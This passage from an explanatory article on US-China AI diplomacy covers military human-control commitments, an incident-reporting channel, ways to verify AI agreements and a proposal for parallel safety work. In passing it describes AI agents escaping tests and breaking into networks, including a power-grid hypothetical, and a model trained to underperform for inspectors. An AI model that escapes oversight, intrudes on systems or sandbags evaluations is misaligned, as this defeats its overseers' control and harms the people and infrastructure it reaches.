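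Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Read literally, the first version would require a person to be involved every time a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile. Neither navy is likely to accept that, because the argument that people are too slow is strongest for missile defense.

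The narrower version would be easier to keep, but it would forbid much less. A general who ordered an offensive by ten thousand drones would have been "involved", even if the drones chose every target. A thousand small attacks in one night might count as one major operation or as a thousand minor ones. The agreement is connected to competition if skipping human approval lets an army shoot first, although Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition. In its April doctrine, the Pentagon already expects that adversaries' advances may require full autonomy.

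Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. A useful next step would be a short written list of actions that always need a person's order, such as attacks on the other country's territory, crewed ships or satellites. These decisions usually allow more time than shooting down a missile, so keeping a person in charge would give up less speed.

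### What the incident channel could do

An incident channel can reduce danger without forbidding anything. Suppose AI agents that an American company is testing break into a Chinese power grid's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might think the United States was preparing for war. Through the channel, they could quickly be told that the agents had escaped, which addresses they were using and when the company expected to stop them. The officials would not have to trust the message, because they could block those addresses and see whether the intrusion ended.

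Nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the details of the channel were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Defining a reportable incident matters because governments have reasons to keep quiet. A government that reports one admits a failure, reveals something about an unreleased system and may give the other side an excuse to retaliate. Reporting is much easier if both sides have already agreed that, for example, any agent that enters a foreign government's network must be reported within 24 hours.

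A communication channel between the two governments helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff who exchange test messages every week may be more reliable than one that leaders use only in a crisis.

### Why missiles are easier to count than software

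Arms control during and after the Cold War worked partly because missiles are large and hard to hide. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year, and inspectors could look into a silo and count. Sullivan argues that AI is harder to verify because nobody can count algorithms like this, let alone determine everything one can do.

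Several differences make the problem worse:

- A second missile takes nearly as much material as the first, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes and keep the copy anywhere.
- A missile has one purpose. As Sullivan notes, the same AI model can help with medical research and with killing people.
- A missile does the same thing next month, while a developer can retrain a model the day after an inspection.
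- Governments own missiles. Competing private companies build most American AI, so a promise from Washington restrains nobody unless the companies have to obey it.

An inspector also cannot be sure of seeing the right model. A developer could present a harmless version and keep a more capable one on another computer, or train a model to do badly on the inspector's questions.

### What inspectors could check instead

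Satellites can see the huge data centres that train leading models, and sales records show where many of their chips went. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. A count of chips would also have to include those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect how AI models are trained. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code that changes if the model changes. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would repeat small parts of it on computers that both sides trusted and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

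Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If 5% of the chips at a site were secretly used for a forbidden model, a random sample of 45 would include at least one of them 90% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁵), whether the site had ten thousand chips or a million. The method fails if the owner can forge the fingerprints, or if the forbidden work happens at a site the inspectors do not know about.

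Combining several methods of verifying an agreement is safer than relying on one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people, including whistleblowers. If the six were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 95% (1 − 0.6⁶). But much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. None of the commitments that Trump and Xi have made provides for this kind of verification.

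Test results would be easier to exchange, and CAISI can already check some of China's because it needs no permission to test Chinese open models. China has no equivalent way to examine the models that American companies keep private, so American officials may have to offer more information than they ask for if they want Beijing to believe that their companies are being careful.

Some of this information is already public, including the safety plans that California requires, China's AI regulations and many of China's technical standards. A country that adopts such rules for its own reasons also gives its rival some evidence that it is taking precautions.

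Human approval of attacks is the hardest thing to verify. Armed forces could keep sealed records of who approved each attack and give the other side digital fingerprints of those records, which would reveal any later changes. After a disputed attack, the accused country could open the relevant record. But it could refuse, and the record would not show whether the officer had thought about the decision or just pressed a button.

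### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the two countries can agree on binding rules with real force at present. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a plan that does not need them:

1. Each country reduces the dangers of its own AI because this protects its own security, whatever the other does.
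2. The two governments share a limited amount about new threats and about ways to detect dangerous abilities, such as evading human control.
3. Researchers outside government discuss less sensitive subjects.
4. Each side learns which precautions the other takes, and which it does not.

Sheehan thinks each country could learn from the other. American researchers have worked on the safety of the most advanced models for longer. Chinese officials have more experience of running a system in which companies must register and test their models, and he argues that this has not slowed innovation dramatically. He thinks the United States could learn from how China updates its technical standards, though he doesn't want it to copy China's censorship.

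The proposal relies mainly on steps that benefit the country taking them, with modest assurance about its rival's precautions. Sheehan writes that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume the worst. Learning about a rival's precautions is also less likely to backfire than learning about its strength. In some race models, closely matched states become less careful when they know each other's strength.

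Parallel safety would not help much when a precaution puts the country that takes it at a serious disadvantage. If a three-month test would really give China the lead, a US government guided by its own interests might refuse the test, even after a friendly exchange about how to run it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. Parallel safety is still a sensible place to start, because each country would keep the benefit of its own precautions if the talks collapsed, which could easily happen. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

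### Would talks help the rival catch up?

Helping a rival test its models can also help it improve them. To find out whether a model could design a dangerous virus, for example, an evaluator needs to know which questions are hard and what a good answer looks like. An AI laboratory could use the same questions to train the model.

Sheehan replies by comparing how much a method improves safety with how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody can measure the two effects so precisely, but some cases are fairly clear. For example, advice on how to detect an agent that has escaped from a test does little to make the agent more capable. Where a method is too risky to share, officials could discuss how they organise tests without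 revealing the questions.

The United States faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of them with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. American officials talked publicly about the locks, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt them too. The locks would not make Soviet bombs more powerful, and Americans would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not use a bomb.

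Safer Chinese AI would also directly benefit Americans, because they use Chinese open models. A hidden fault in one of these models could harm an American company as easily as a Chinese one. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Discussing test methods would probably help China catch up far less than sales of advanced chips and large-scale distillation do.

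Chinese experts have the opposite worry. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. The timing of the chip restrictions gives his view some support. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the same week as the summit.

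China might therefore ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse and walk away if chips are all China wants, because a government that adopts precautions only as a favour will not carry them out well. This argument is persuasive for complicated work such as finding faults in a model, but weaker for an incident channel or a data centre inspection, where a reluctant partner could still be useful.

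### What if the other side cheats?

States have broken arms agreements. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. The treaty had no inspections, and laboratories that make weapons can look much like those that make vaccines. Like germ weapons, AI software that broke an agreement would be harder to spot than missiles, so an agreement that relied on promises alone would be fragile.

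Sheehan's plan avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on trust. American officials should not simply believe a Chinese official who says that China takes a danger seriously, but in a long technical discussion they can often tell whether the Chinese side has thought hard about it. They can learn much less about what China will do, since the experts they talk to may have no power over its companies or its army.

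Even imperfect inspections can help with commitments that a state would be tempted to break. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the United States does better to race if it believes the chance that China is racing is above 56%. Suppose its estimate starts at 60%, and inspectors would catch a racing China half the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to 43% (0.3/0.7), and holding back becomes the better choice. A deeply suspicious government that started at 90% would need inspections that caught about 86% of violations before a clean result could change its decision.

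The harm from cheating also depends on how soon the other side finds out. If the United States entered a joint pause with a six-month lead and China secretly kept working, discovery after a month would still leave the United States about five months ahead. If discovery took a year, China would already be ahead. Two governments that distrust each other could start with a pause of a few weeks and extend it by a few weeks after each successful inspection, so that neither risked losing more than a few weeks to cheating.
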